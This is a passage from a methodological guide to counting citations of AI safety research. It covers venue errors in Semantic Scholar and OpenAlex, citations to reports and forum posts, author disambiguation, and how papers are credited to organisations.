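| ICML | 2013–2025 | 2,662 | 5,890 | 41% |
| Total | | 19,822 | 21,053 | |

The shares in the last column are based on the paper totals Ratul and colleagues report for their own collection. The ICLR share is a minimum because its total also includes papers from 2026.

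The wrongly included records fell into three recurring types:

- **Whole proceedings:** Semantic Scholar returned a volume, such as the proceedings of the 24th AAAI conference, as if it were a paper.
- **Workshop and symposium papers:** These had the same venue name as the main conference.
- **Duplicates:** A paper had more than one record because Semantic Scholar had confused its preprint and published versions.

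Ratul and colleagues don't give a count for each type. The second type matters most for a citation ranking because it gives workshop papers undeserved status. A whole volume is easy to spot by its title, and merging removes the duplicates.

Comparing totals is a poor way to find these errors, because extra and missing papers cancel out. Semantic Scholar's list for AAAI 2023 had 1,231 extra records and lacked 806 papers, so its total was only 425 too high despite 2,037 errors. Its list for NeurIPS 2023 had 381 extra records and lacked 351 papers, so its total was only 30 too high.

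Some of the AAAI errors depend on which tracks count as part of the main conference. AAAI publishes many tracks together, and Ratul and colleagues had a language model choose which ones to keep based on their names. If the model left out AAAI's 2023 special track on safe and robust AI, correct records of safety papers would have counted as errors.

### Missing papers and indexing delay

Ratul and colleagues attribute the extreme numbers of missing papers from 2024 and 2025 to a delay in Semantic Scholar's indexing, so they exclude both years when they name the worst year for each conference. The ICML figures fit this explanation. No earlier year had more than 427 missing papers, so the 11 years from 2013 to 2023 account for at most 4,697 of the 5,890 missing papers, and at least 1,193 must be from 2024 and 2025.

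According to the caption of their table, the worst-year figures leave out 2024 and 2025, but the ICLR row gives 2024 as the worst year, with 1,515 extra records and 1,295 missing papers. ICLR accepted 2,260 papers that year, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, so 57% were missing. The figure may be correct, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures for the other three conferences, which were chosen with 2024 and 2025 excluded.

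Delay is also a weak explanation for so many missing ICLR papers if Semantic Scholar listed them under another venue or year. Elazar and colleagues found nearly all the accepted ICLR papers when they searched by title. Ratul and colleagues requested papers by conference and year, which would miss any paper that Semantic Scholar listed under arXiv.

Dates may also be part of the problem, since Semantic Scholar dates a paper by its first appearance online. ICLR and AAAI meet early in the year and take submissions the year before, so many of their papers appear on arXiv the year before the conference. NeurIPS takes submissions in spring and meets in December of the same year. If a search for ICLR 2024 leaves out papers dated 2023 and picks up early versions of ICLR 2025 papers, it will both miss many papers and return many extra ones. This would help explain why NeurIPS did so much better than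 ICLR and AAAI. However, Ratul and colleagues don't mention papers from the wrong year among the extra records they inspected, so this explanation needs testing.

A researcher can investigate why papers seem to be missing from a database by searching for a sample of them by title. If the records exist under a different venue or date, the citations are still available and only the venue or date needs correcting. If there is no record, repeating the search a few months later will show whether the database was just slow to add the papers.

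### Did OpenAlex lose conference papers?

Haupka found that the number of conference works in OpenAlex fell by 42%, or 562,523 DOIs, after the Walden rewrite. He counted the DOIs in each snapshot but didn't track individual papers between them, so OpenAlex may have lost the papers or moved them to another category.

Besides the growth in repository records, the number of DOIs with no source type rose by 4.7 million. These increases were large enough to include relabelled conference papers, but many of the records were new, so the increases don't show what happened to the conference papers.

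OpenAlex's later corrections show how much labels can change without any change in the papers. Priem (2026) reported in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* that, in February 2026, 20.6 million works gained a source that OpenAlex had previously failed to identify. In July, OpenAlex engineer Mantena wrote *An Overhaul of Type Classification* (2026), which described a new system for classifying documents. The system's first run relabeled existing works, raising the number of conference papers from 2.8 million to 18.2 million.

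The July correction concerns a work's type, which describes the document, such as a conference paper or a book review. Haupka counted by source type, which describes where the work appeared, such as a journal, conference or repository. Mantena wrote that OpenAlex planned to apply the same approach to sources next, so conference counts may change again. Anyone who publishes one should state which field it uses and the snapshot date.

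Relabelling is the likelier explanation for most of the 42% fall, because the labels were so unreliable. Confirming this would require looking up the DOIs filed under conferences in the September 2025 snapshot in a current one. Any DOI that now has a different source was relabelled. If a DOI is missing, the paper would also need to be searched for by title, because OpenAlex may have merged its record into another.

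The result might still reveal little about the main machine learning conferences, because Haupka counted only works with DOIs, and the NeurIPS proceedings that include *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* don't assign them.

Older OpenAlex data can also label conference papers as articles, because in July 2023 OpenAlex merged journal articles, conference papers and preprints into a single type called "article" (Portenoy, 2023, *Upcoming changes to Work types and Source types*). The original labels remained in a second field, `type_crossref`. After the Walden release, users found that this field had gone and that there were new fields called `raw_type` and `raw_source_name`, according to the forum thread *Errors and inconsistencies in OpenAlex API documentation and API responses* (2025). Judging by their names, the new fields hold what the supplier originally sent, which would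 make them useful for tracing relabelled papers.

In a test on 1,000 works, the new system assigned the correct type to 78%, compared with 69% for the old labels. It defaults to "article" when there is no evidence of another type, so a search limited to conference papers will still miss some.

### Correcting venues from official lists

It is safer to start from each conference's own list of papers than to ask a database for everything it files under that conference:

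1. Download the lists of accepted papers from the official proceedings. ICLR links to its accepted papers from 2013 to 2025 on OpenReview. OpenReview also shows rejected ICLR submissions, as *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) notes, so keep only those marked as accepted.
2. Make a separate list of workshop papers from OpenReview, PMLR and the workshops' websites.
3. Compare both lists with dblp.
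4. Match the papers to database records by arXiv number or DOI where possible, and otherwise by title and authors.
5. Record the corrected venue and the workshop status in separate fields, and keep the database's original entry.

For the second step, a program can use OpenReview's web addresses to separate workshop papers from main conference papers. The address in *[CFP] AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026 (deadline Aug 29)*, a call for workshop papers, contains "/Workshop/" after the conference and year. OpenReview won't have every workshop, though, because NeurIPS let its 2025 workshops use another submission system, CMT, and made OpenReview compulsory only in 2026.

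dblp is good at separating conference and workshop papers but has few of the workshops. In dblp's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)*, the two tracks are separate for most years up to 2018. After that, the page has three workshops from 2019 and a track for very short papers in 2023 and 2024, but nothing from workshops in 2020, 2021, 2022 or 2025. A paper's absence from dblp is therefore no evidence that it wasn't at a workshop.

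Matching papers between databases on a large scale leaves many unmatched. Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, combined dblp with OpenAlex because many conference names in OpenAlex were missing or ambiguous. They accepted a match if the year was the same, the authors' surnames were in the same order, and the titles differed by no more than 25% of their characters. They found unique matches for 53% of dblp's papers (3.72 million of 7.03 million).

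Some of the other 47% may be in OpenAlex. The rule rejects any pair with different years, which would exclude a conference paper that OpenAlex had dated by its preprint. For a list of a few hundred safety papers, it is practical to allow a difference of a year or two and check the doubtful pairs by hand. The rule is less strict about titles. It allows 12 changed characters in the 50-character title of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, so it could confuse two similarly named papers by the same authors.

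A corrected entry for Perez and Ribeiro's paper might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conference | NeurIPS |
| Year | 2022 |
| Status | Workshop |
| Workshop | ML Safety Workshop |
| Evidence | arXiv comments; ML Anthology |
| Venue in the database | Copied unchanged, with the snapshot date |

Each version of a paper should have its own publication status, because the same work can appear at a workshop and later at a main conference. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers not to accept work already published at a machine learning conference, so the workshop version normally comes first. Once the versions are merged, the work can count as a main conference paper and keep its workshop history. Papers without a confirmed venue should have the status "unknown", since labelling them "preprint" would hide the fact that nobody knows whether they appeared at one.

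### What a "top conferences only" filter removes

Researchers sometimes keep only papers from leading conferences, as a quick test of quality. The filter's effect on the five example works depends on whether the venues are right:

| Work | With correct venues | With a plausible database error |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Removed | Removed |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Kept | Removed, if its venue is given as arXiv |
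| *Ignore Previous Prompt* | Removed | Kept, if its venue is given as NeurIPS |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Removed | Removed |
| Cotra's report on AI timelines | Removed | Removed |

With both errors, the filter would keep the workshop paper and remove the only one of the five works published at a main conference. Correcting the venues fixes those two results but doesn't change the results for the other three works, which have no conference version.

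## Counting citations to nonprofit reports, laboratory web articles and forum posts

Two of the five example works, the transformer circuits article and Cotra's report on AI timelines, have no journal or conference venue, DOI or arXiv number. Librarians use the term "grey literature" for reports, web articles and other work issued outside journals and conference proceedings. A database can miss a citation to one of these works even if the reference contains no errors.

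There is little evidence on how often AI safety papers cite grey literature. One small sample is the last 22 of the 96 entries in the alphabetical bibliography of a governance paper by Strauss and colleagues. Eight are preprints or conference papers, one is a book, and 13 are web pages, news stories, reports or videos. About five of those 13 are arguably research, including a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a collection of essays on LessWrong. A technical paper would probably cite fewer such sources.

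### What each database does with the citation

OpenAlex keeps a citation to a report only if it has a record of that report. Otherwise, the citing paper's record shows a shorter reference list, as in the nine-reference example from Borrego and Urbano, and a user can't recover the missing entries from within OpenAlex.

The difficulty for a nonprofit report is getting a record in OpenAlex. Once grey literature has one, it can collect many citations, as the manual for the statistical language R has.

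According to its *Search Help*, Google Scholar can list articles it hasn't found online if other scholarly articles refer to them, and it labels these results "citation". These entries can have high citation counts. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management researcher, writes in *Google Scholar: Stray citations* (2022) that two of her more highly cited works have this label: a research monograph and Publish or Perish, her free program for retrieving Google Scholar counts.

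The same label appears on most of what Harzing calls stray citations, small duplicate entries that arise when a misspelled name or title keeps a citation from being added to the main record. Publish or Perish has a button that removes every citation-only entry at once. This helps tidy a list of journal articles, but on a list of AI safety work it could remove the reports themselves.

A report also needs a record in Semantic Scholar before it can have a citation count there. A laboratory's web article may have a record because the database crawls the web. It isn't clear what Semantic Scholar does with references that match no record.

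Scopus and Web of Science keep these citations outside their standard counts, as secondary documents and cited references.

### Tracing the two example works

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lists 25 authors and a full publication date, which is more than many web articles provide. Google Scholar accepts web pages as well as PDFs, so the article could have a full entry. But the name of the series, "Transformer Circuits Thread", appears above the title. According to Google Scholar's guidelines, its software sometimes mistakes the name of a journal or repository for a paper's title. When that happens across a whole site, Google Scholar may leave out many of the papers, because it often treats documents with the same title as duplicates.

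OpenAlex probably has no record of the article by Elhage and colleagues, since Strauss and colleagues report that OpenAlex omits papers published on company websites. *Data Leverage References*, an online bibliography that checks its entries against outside sources, lists the article as "Not found in external databases". The bibliography doesn't name those databases, so the listing is only weak evidence that OpenAlex lacks the article.

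Cotra's report is a harder case. The report is in a shared Google Drive folder, and she announced it on a forum. Neither fits Google Scholar's rules for host sites well.

| Database | Transformer circuits article | Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Full entry if the software reads the page correctly, otherwise citation-only | Probably citation-only entries, under several titles |
| Semantic Scholar | A count only if it has a record | A count only if it has a record, and only for matching titles |
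| OpenAlex | Probably no record, so citations are lost | Probably no record, so citations are lost |

These are predictions based on each database's rules. A title search will show whether a record exists, and it should cover every title the work has had.

### Similar cases at other organisations

Strauss and colleagues cite a CSET report in the way authors typically cite think tanks. Their bibliography entry lists two authors, a title, an institution, a year and a web address. It gives no DOI, so a database would have to match the citation by title even if the report has a DOI.

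Google Scholar also usually leaves out documents without authors, so a report published only under an organisation's name may have just a citation-only entry. Numbering reports helps, because Google Scholar's guidelines ask for a technical report's institution and report number in order to recognise citations to it.

Some organisations publish research in forms that hardly fit a citation database. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of safety research from December 2020, Riedel and Deibel say that AI Impacts, a forecasting group, divided much of its research between a blog and a wiki. By then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had stopped publishing its research by default, and no search can find citations to work that nobody outside an organisation has seen.

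Forum posts are probably the worst covered. One of the database's compilers wrote in the comments on its announcement that posts on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum don't collect citations on Google Scholar. That may be slightly too strong, since a post that papers cite formally could have a citation-only entry. The compiler suggested finding the most notable posts by upvotes and comment counts. Those figures measure attention from forum readers, so they can't replace citations in a ranking that also includes papers.

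### Recovering the missing citations

The first step in counting citations to a report is to list every form in which they might appear. Cotra's report, for example, may be cited as "Draft report on AI timelines" or as a variant of "Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors". Organisations also change names. Riedel and Deibel note that the Center on Long-Term Risk used to be the Foundational Research Institute, so its older reports may appear under either name.

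A work can also be cited by different web addresses. The transformer circuits article is on its series' website, but Anthropic's company website also has two pages about it. Riedel and Deibel posted their announcement on two forums, and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has another copy. A search for one address finds only the citations that use it.

With the variants in hand, there are three main ways to look for citations.

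The main difficulty with cited reference search in Web of Science is that one work can have many entries. Harzing looked up *Culture's Consequences*, a management book by Geert Hofstede with two editions. Two main entries held more than 14,000 citations between them, and over 100 stray entries held the rest. In many cases, the citing paper had the reference right, and the error seems to have come from the database's data entry.

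Web of Science also cut titles to 20 characters and dropped apostrophes, so the book appeared as "Cultures Consequence". If it still does this, the transformer circuits article will be listed under "A Mathematical Frame", and Cotra's report under "Draft report on AI t", "Forecasting transfor" and "Forecasting TAI with". Searching by author and year, then reading the results, is safer than searching for the full title.

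Someone who missed all of Hofstede's stray entries would still have counted most of the citations. Cotra's report has no single established title, so its citations are probably spread more evenly across entries, and missing one entry could leave out a large share of them.

A researcher can search the full text of papers in Google Scholar for a title in quotation marks and look through the papers that contain it. The search also finds citing papers that are only on arXiv. Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results per query.

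A search for "biological anchors" will return some papers that mention the idea without citing the report, or that use the phrase in an unrelated sense, so someone has to check each bibliography. The search also misses papers that misspell the title. Searching for a web address avoids the problem of common phrases, but long addresses often break across lines in a PDF, and software may then fail to recognise them.

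Anyone can download the LaTeX source files that most machine learning authors upload to arXiv. These files contain the bibliography as text, so a program can search thousands of papers for a title or web address without first extracting text from PDFs.

The main mistake to avoid is counting every entry in a `.bib` file, which is the author's own collection of references and may include many that the paper never cites. A `.bbl` file normally contains only the references that appear in the finished paper. Where only a `.bib` file is available, the program should check that the paper's text cites each entry before counting it.

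Strict matching on authors can also reject valid entries. The entry for the transformer circuits article in *Data Leverage References* lists only the first ten of its 25 authors, so a rule that required most authors to match would reject it. Matching on title words and the first author's surname is a better test.

This method covers only papers on arXiv, and some authors upload only a PDF. But it includes preprints whose references Scopus leaves out, so it complements a cited reference search. Many citing papers will appear in both sets of results, so duplicates need to be merged before counting. Saving the text of each reference lets others check the result.

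### Looking up a count by title

Strauss and colleagues used a quicker method. They collected papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, then looked up citation counts in Google Scholar through SerpApi, a service that retrieves search results for programs. They took the count from the first relevant result for each title, then tried exact and approximate title matching, but 43 works in their dataset still had no count. Such works should stay marked as missing, because a zero would mean that nobody had cited them.

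The method is practical for a long list, but it can select a stray entry with three citations instead of the main record with 300. Checking the best-known works by hand would catch the worst errors.

A more serious problem arises if only some of the counts come from Google Scholar. The study's main text describes filling in missing citation counts, but its appendix describes assigning Google Scholar counts without limiting this to the missing ones. If the university papers kept their OpenAlex counts, the comparison would favour the two companies, because Google Scholar usually finds more citations. This couldn't explain the whole corporate lead, however, because Google DeepMind's papers came from OpenAlex, like the universities' papers, and had more citations for generative AI research than those of the top four universities combined.

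### What an arXiv copy or a DOI changes

Some organisations post the same report on their website and on arXiv. Others register a DOI by depositing it in a repository. Either step can change the count without any change in how many papers cite the report:

| Database | Website only | With a DOI from DataCite | With an arXiv copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Full or citation-only entry | Full entry likelier, if it finds the repository copy | Full entry, with versions grouped |
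| Semantic Scholar | Depends on whether it has a record | Depends on whether it has a record | Record with a count |
| OpenAlex | Citations usually lost | Record, possibly in the expansion corpus | Usually a record with a count |
| Scopus | Secondary documents | Secondary documents | Secondary documents, perhaps also a preprint record without a count |
| Web of Science | Cited reference search | Cited reference search | Count in the Preprint Citation Index |

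A DOI alone is of limited help in counting citations to a report. A Crossref DOI is more likely than a DataCite DOI to put the report in OpenAlex's core. With either, when authors cite the report's web address instead of its DOI, the database has to match the citation by title.

A report's citation count can also depend on when the report reaches arXiv. If that happens two years after publication, OpenAlex may already have dropped references to it from papers that cited it in the meantime, and the count will stay too low unless OpenAlex processes their bibliographies again. Google Scholar is also slow to update existing records.

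Formal publication can also make an old work look new. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but formally published in 2020. Riedel and Deibel, who give this example, replace the earlier date with the publication date under their rule. A ranking by citations per year would then include at least three years of citations from before the paper's official date.

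Suppose 100 papers cite each of two reports, one on arXiv and the other only on a nonprofit's website. OpenAlex might record 70 citations for the arXiv report and none for the other. A ranking based on those counts would put the arXiv report far ahead, although researchers cited the two equally often.

Part of the gap between arXiv reports and website reports could be real, because an arXiv copy may bring in readers who then cite the work, and organisations may post the reports they think are most important there. Correcting for the gap by multiplying the second report's count by a fixed factor would therefore be a mistake. It would be fairer to search the same citing papers for both reports, using title variants and web addresses, whether or not either report has a database record. If that is too much work for a whole list, the ranking should at least mark which reports have an arXiv copy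 or a DOI.

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled by hand an early list of this kind of work on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess safety organisations and to give later projects a bibliography to build on.

Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of papers, books and reports produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, and found about 360. They also collected about 570 items that were older, from elsewhere or in less formal formats such as blog posts. They asked the organisations for lists of their research, and almost all replied. They also checked the references in review articles. They acknowledge that these methods work less well for researchers outside such organisations.

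The database counts white papers, which an institution endorses without outside peer review, as ordinary research. Riedel and Deibel took citation counts from Google Scholar with an add-on for the reference manager Zotero, and looked them up by hand when the add-on found nothing. They also corrected a couple of counts where the add-on had matched the wrong paper.

They left web content out of their main analysis because their coverage of it was too haphazard, and this affected the trend they found. The number of traditionally formatted technical safety papers fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but the total including web content rose from 125 to 161. Neither trend proves whether research output grew or shrank, because the first leaves out web content and the second counts a blog post the same as a paper, though a typical post is a smaller piece of research.

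The database appears to be unmaintained. Riedel and Deibel added a licence to the announcement in May 2021, but a search website that others built for the database that August had no data later than December 2020. A reader asked whether there would be another update and got no reply. The list is still a good source of older reports that database searches miss, but anyone using it would need to collect new citation counts.

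*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a newer list of papers that covers later work. Its compiler was working on adding forum and blog posts, starting from the StampyAI project's dataset of alignment research.

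## Assigning papers to the right authors and organisations

A researcher can add up the citation counts of individual works to get a total for each person or organisation. These totals depend on whether the database correctly records which J. Zhang wrote a paper and where that person worked. Harzing showed in *The myth of the academic superstar* (2026) that failing to separate people with the same name seriously distorts Clarivate's ranking of the most cited 1% of academics.

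### How software groups papers by author

Author disambiguation means deciding which papers belong to the same person. Subramanian, King and colleagues (2021), in *S2AND*, published a method that now runs on Semantic Scholar, according to the Allen Institute for AI. It has three steps:

1. **Blocking:** The software puts all author entries with the same surname and first initial into one block, because comparing every entry in the database with every other would take too long.
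2. **Comparing pairs:** Within a block, a model estimates the probability that two entries refer to the same person. It compares first and middle names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, venues, years and references. It also considers how common the name is and how similar the papers' subjects are.
3. **Grouping:** The software joins the most similar entries into groups, then joins similar groups, until no two are similar enough. It measures the similarity of two groups by averaging over all pairs of entries, so one chance resemblance can't join two large groups.

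The software never compares entries from different blocks. If a researcher changes surname, this method can't connect the earlier papers to the later ones.

Subramanian and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1. For each paper, the score combines the share of papers in its profile that are by its author with the share of that author's papers that the profile contains. If the software splits an author's ten papers into two profiles of five, each paper scores 0.67.

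The method averaged 0.900 on seven test collections, compared with 0.784 for Semantic Scholar's rules at the time. It scored 0.880 without affiliation data and 0.883 without co-author data. A missing affiliation therefore has a limited effect on author profiles, but it can remove a paper from an organisation's total.

OpenAlex uses similar evidence to match papers to authors. Its *Disambiguation* lists six signals: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citation patterns and ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. OpenAlex introduced this system in July 2023 and gave every author a new ID, so older lists of author IDs need rebuilding.

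OpenAlex is still correcting its author profiles. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reported that it had split about 3.2 million profiles that mixed different people, using conflicting ORCIDs as evidence. It had not yet used ORCIDs to rejoin profiles that it had wrongly split. Some profiles still combined people with completely different names, because the software gave other signals more weight. Semantic Scholar has a simple rule against this, which stops it from merging a John with a James.

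### Profiles that authors edit themselves

Researchers create their own Google Scholar profiles and choose which papers to list. They know which papers they wrote, so a careful researcher's profile should be more accurate than an automatic one. But creating and maintaining a profile is optional. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, warn that people who maintain such profiles may be unrepresentative. A ranking of safety researchers based on Google Scholar profiles would leave out anyone without one, however often people cite their work.

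The same ORCID identifier works across databases, but an ORCID profile lists a person's papers without showing which author on each paper is that person. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, reported that this had caused errors after OpenAlex used ORCID data to connect 56 million author entries. OpenAlex later estimated that ORCID data was right about 95% of the time. The other 5% did disproportionate damage because older versions of the software had treated ORCID data as always correct.

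A third approach relies on editors. *New Author System in the ACL Anthology* (2026) explains that the Anthology, a collection of papers on computational linguistics, first groups papers by name, and its staff then correct the groups by hand. This is also practical for a list of a few hundred safety papers.

### Split and merged profiles

A split spreads one person's papers over several profiles, while a merge, also called lumping, puts several people's papers into one profile. Borrego and Urbano found that OpenAlex had split the papers of the economist Claudia Goldin, whom its homepage suggested as an example search, over three profiles.

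Splitting one person's papers between two profiles lowers their position in a ranking of people, while merging different people's papers into one profile can put a person who doesn't exist at the top. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, consider merging the worse error because it is harder to undo. Two profiles of one person are easy to join, but someone has to sort a merged profile paper by paper.

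Common accuracy scores can penalise splitting one author's papers more than mixing in someone else's, even though splitting does less harm. In an example from Cappelli and colleagues, the software splits an author's ten papers into two groups of five and adds three papers by someone else to one group. A score that counts wrongly separated and wrongly joined pairs of papers records 25 errors for the split (5 × 5) and 15 for the merge (5 × 3).

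When a database splits one author into two profiles, it counts that person twice, which lowers the organisation's citations per author. The organisation's total citations stay the same if the affiliations are right. *Who is leading in AI?*, the 2023 study by Epoch AI, found that about 2% of company authors in OpenAlex were duplicates of this kind, and 3% to 6% at Chinese companies.

### Error rates and Chinese names

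Zhao and Chen checked 900 researchers from each of China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. They used a language model with web search to help establish who wrote what, then looked up the researchers' IDs in Clarivate's data and in OpenAlex.

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with several Clarivate IDs | 147 | 104 | 112 |
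| Researchers with no Clarivate ID | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Clarivate IDs shared by several people | 40 | 5 | 171 |
| Researchers with several OpenAlex IDs | 87 | 54 | Not reported |
| Researchers with no OpenAlex ID | 72 | 108 | Not reported |

Splits were more common among the Chinese researchers than the Americans in both databases, at 16% against 12% in Clarivate's data and 10% against 6% in OpenAlex. The figure of 171 shared European IDs differs so much from the other two that it needs confirming.

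The three samples differed in difficulty. Zhao and Chen looked for names linked to two or three email addresses, and found 523 such researchers in China but only 241 in the United States. They filled the remaining places with easier cases. They also excluded names with more than three addresses, which would have removed many of the most common Chinese names. The uneven mix of hard and easy cases exaggerates the gap between the countries, but the exclusion probably narrows it. The OpenAlex figures also predate the 2026 repairs.

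Semantic Scholar's method has the same weakness. It scored 0.710 on a test collection of Chinese names and at least 0.866 on each of the other six, partly because names with different Chinese characters can become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. The collection also included many junior authors with few papers, who are harder to identify.

These errors matter for AI safety because many machine learning researchers have Chinese names. Augustyn reported in *Significant errors in author information* (May 2026) that OpenAlex had apparently combined Miaosen Pang with a biomedical researcher. The downloadable snapshot also gave Miaosen Pang's name as "Marion Pang".

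### Why arXiv papers often lack an affiliation

Authors usually print their affiliations on the first page of a paper, but arXiv doesn't require them in its structured data. Afif (2017) had this problem when trying to map new arXiv papers by location (*How to get affiliations for all authors?*). A database that relies on arXiv's record may therefore list authors without their affiliations, unless it also extracts them from the PDF.

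Once a database has the text of an affiliation, its software has to work out which organisation the text names. Both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex match the text to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives organisations permanent identifiers. In tests, the first choice of Semantic Scholar's matching program was right about 97% of the time, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *S2AFF*. But a new safety nonprofit that isn't in the registry has no ROR identifier to match.

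COMET, a community effort to improve the data attached to permanent identifiers, has now extracted affiliations for nearly all of arXiv, with support from the California Digital Library. COMET (2026) converted the PDFs to text, used a small language model to pick out each author's affiliations, and matched these to ROR. The resulting free dataset covers about 2.8 million papers up to December 2025 and has 12.1 million pairs of authors and affiliations, 75.8% of them with a ROR identifier.

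A researcher can join this dataset to a list of safety papers by arXiv number and count an organisation's preprints without opening every PDF. The unmatched quarter can still be searched by organisation name, because the dataset keeps the original text. About 10,000 papers, well under 1%, are missing because they were too long for the model, and these could include some of the longest laboratory reports.

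### The fall in OpenAlex's affiliation coverage

OpenAlex lost many affiliations in the Walden rewrite of November 2025. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) compared snapshots from before and after the rewrite for 13.5 million journal articles published since 2018. The new version had an institution for 1.28 million fewer articles.

| Year of publication | Articles with an institution before Walden | After Walden |
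|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95% | 84% |
| 2025 | 61% | 54% |

Few 2025 articles had affiliations even in the older snapshot, which the rewrite can't explain. Jahn attributes much of that to publishers that don't send affiliations to Crossref, including Elsevier. Only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution after the rewrite. But the same 2023 articles lost affiliations between the two snapshots, which points to a fault at OpenAlex.

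In early 2026, OpenAlex added 23.9 million affiliation texts that were missing from its lookup table, which it said restored institutions for about 20 million works. The fix doesn't help works whose affiliations OpenAlex never received.

More recent data suggests that coverage is good enough to rank large universities. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) compared 200 German institutions in October 2026, using journals with similar article totals in both databases. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, but the two databases ranked the institutions in nearly the same order.

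That result is not very reassuring for a small safety organisation. A university with thousands of papers can lose 7% of them without changing rank, while a nonprofit with 40 papers may depend on one or two for most of its citations. The comparison also covered only journals. Schubert (2025), in *Works not affiliated to university*, checked about 48,000 publications from Stockholm University before the rewrite and found that OpenAlex listed 8,000 of them without linking them to the university. The problem seemed more common for works other than journal articles.

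Because of wrong affiliations, databases also credit organisations with papers that aren't theirs. Borrego and Urbano cite a 2024 study of a French engineering school in which OpenAlex found 93% of the school's known publications, but 24% of the papers it listed under the school belonged elsewhere.

### Epoch's corrections to the OpenAI data

When Epoch AI compared companies for *Who is leading in AI?*, OpenAlex linked only 81 works to OpenAI, although 236 works named the company in their affiliation text. For DeepMind, the figures were 801 and 1,182, so OpenAlex had linked about two thirds of DeepMind's works but only about one third of OpenAI's.

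One of the missing works was the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its OpenAlex record didn't include OpenAI's name even in the affiliation text, so searching that text would have missed the paper too.

OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a paper it hadn't produced. The paper introduced AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the current wave of AI research. A journal reprinted it in 2017, by which time one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to OpenAI. OpenAlex listed the OpenAI affiliation under the wrong author, Geoffrey Hinton. The reprint had 18,199 citations, more than all of OpenAI's other works in the data combined. Epoch removed the reprint because the original paper had no company affiliation.

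To find the missing works, Epoch collected titles from OpenAI's research page and matched them to records in OpenAlex. It then credited OpenAI for an author if their affiliation text named the company or they had an OpenAI affiliation on another paper. The second rule would be risky by itself, since people change jobs, but OpenAI had listed these papers as its own.

| | Before adding the works | After |
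|---|---|---|
| Works | 81 | 163 |
| Total citations | About 13,000 | About 20,000 |
| Average number of authors a year | 16 | 31 |
| Citations per author per year | 163 | 96 |

The correction raised OpenAI's total by about half but lowered its citations per author by 41%. The new works added authors faster than citations, but this explains only part of the fall, because dividing the growth in citations by the growth in authors would give a drop of about 21%.

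The rest probably comes from how Epoch calculated the average. It divided citations by authors separately for each year, then averaged the yearly results, so a year with two authors counted as much as a year with fifty. An invented example with two years shows the effect:

| | Citations before | Authors before | Ratio before | Citations after | Authors after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
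| Year 1 | 600 | 2 | 300 | 900 | 6 | 150 |
| Year 2 | 900 | 30 | 30 | 1,500 | 50 | 30 |
| Total or average | 1,500 | 16 | 165 | 2,400 | 28 | 90 |

Total citations rise by 60%, but the average ratio of citations to authors falls by 45%, entirely because the first year has four more authors. Citations per author is therefore sensitive to small changes in a young organisation's data, and missing papers can make the organisation look better than it is.

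### Checking a safety organisation's papers

Safety organisations' papers are harder to attribute than those of most companies because many involve fellows and visitors, and staff often move between laboratories. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so crediting papers to their authors' current employers would wrongly assign this one to Anthropic.

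A reliable check takes six steps:

1. **Set the rule for credit.** The simplest is to credit the organisations printed on the earliest public version of the paper.
2. **List the organisation's names and identifiers.** Include former names, abbreviations, its ROR record and any parent body. A search for a university may or may not include its research centres. In Scopus, Lovakov and Sterligov found 239,000 papers for one Munich university with its sub-units and 202,000 without them.
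3. **Make a dated list of people.** Record when each employee, fellow or visitor started and left, with any ORCID and other spellings of the name.
4. **Gather papers from several sources.** Combine the database's institution search, a search of the affiliation text, the COMET dataset, the organisation's website, and papers by the people on the list. Allow some months after each departure, since papers often appear late.
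5. **Read the first page of each paper.** A listed person's paper may come from another job, and a matching name may belong to someone else. If there are too many papers to read, start with the most cited.
6. **Record the evidence and the person's role.** This makes it easy to produce totals with and without fellows and visitors.

Some cases need a decision before the counting starts:

| Case | Suggested treatment |
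|---|---|
| A fellow lists both a university and the safety organisation | Credit both, and mark the author as a fellow |
| A visitor lists only a university but thanks the organisation in the acknowledgements | Credit the university, and record the support separately |
| An author changes jobs between the preprint and the conference version | Credit the employer on the preprint, and note the change |
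| A journal reprints a paper after an author has moved | Keep the original affiliation |

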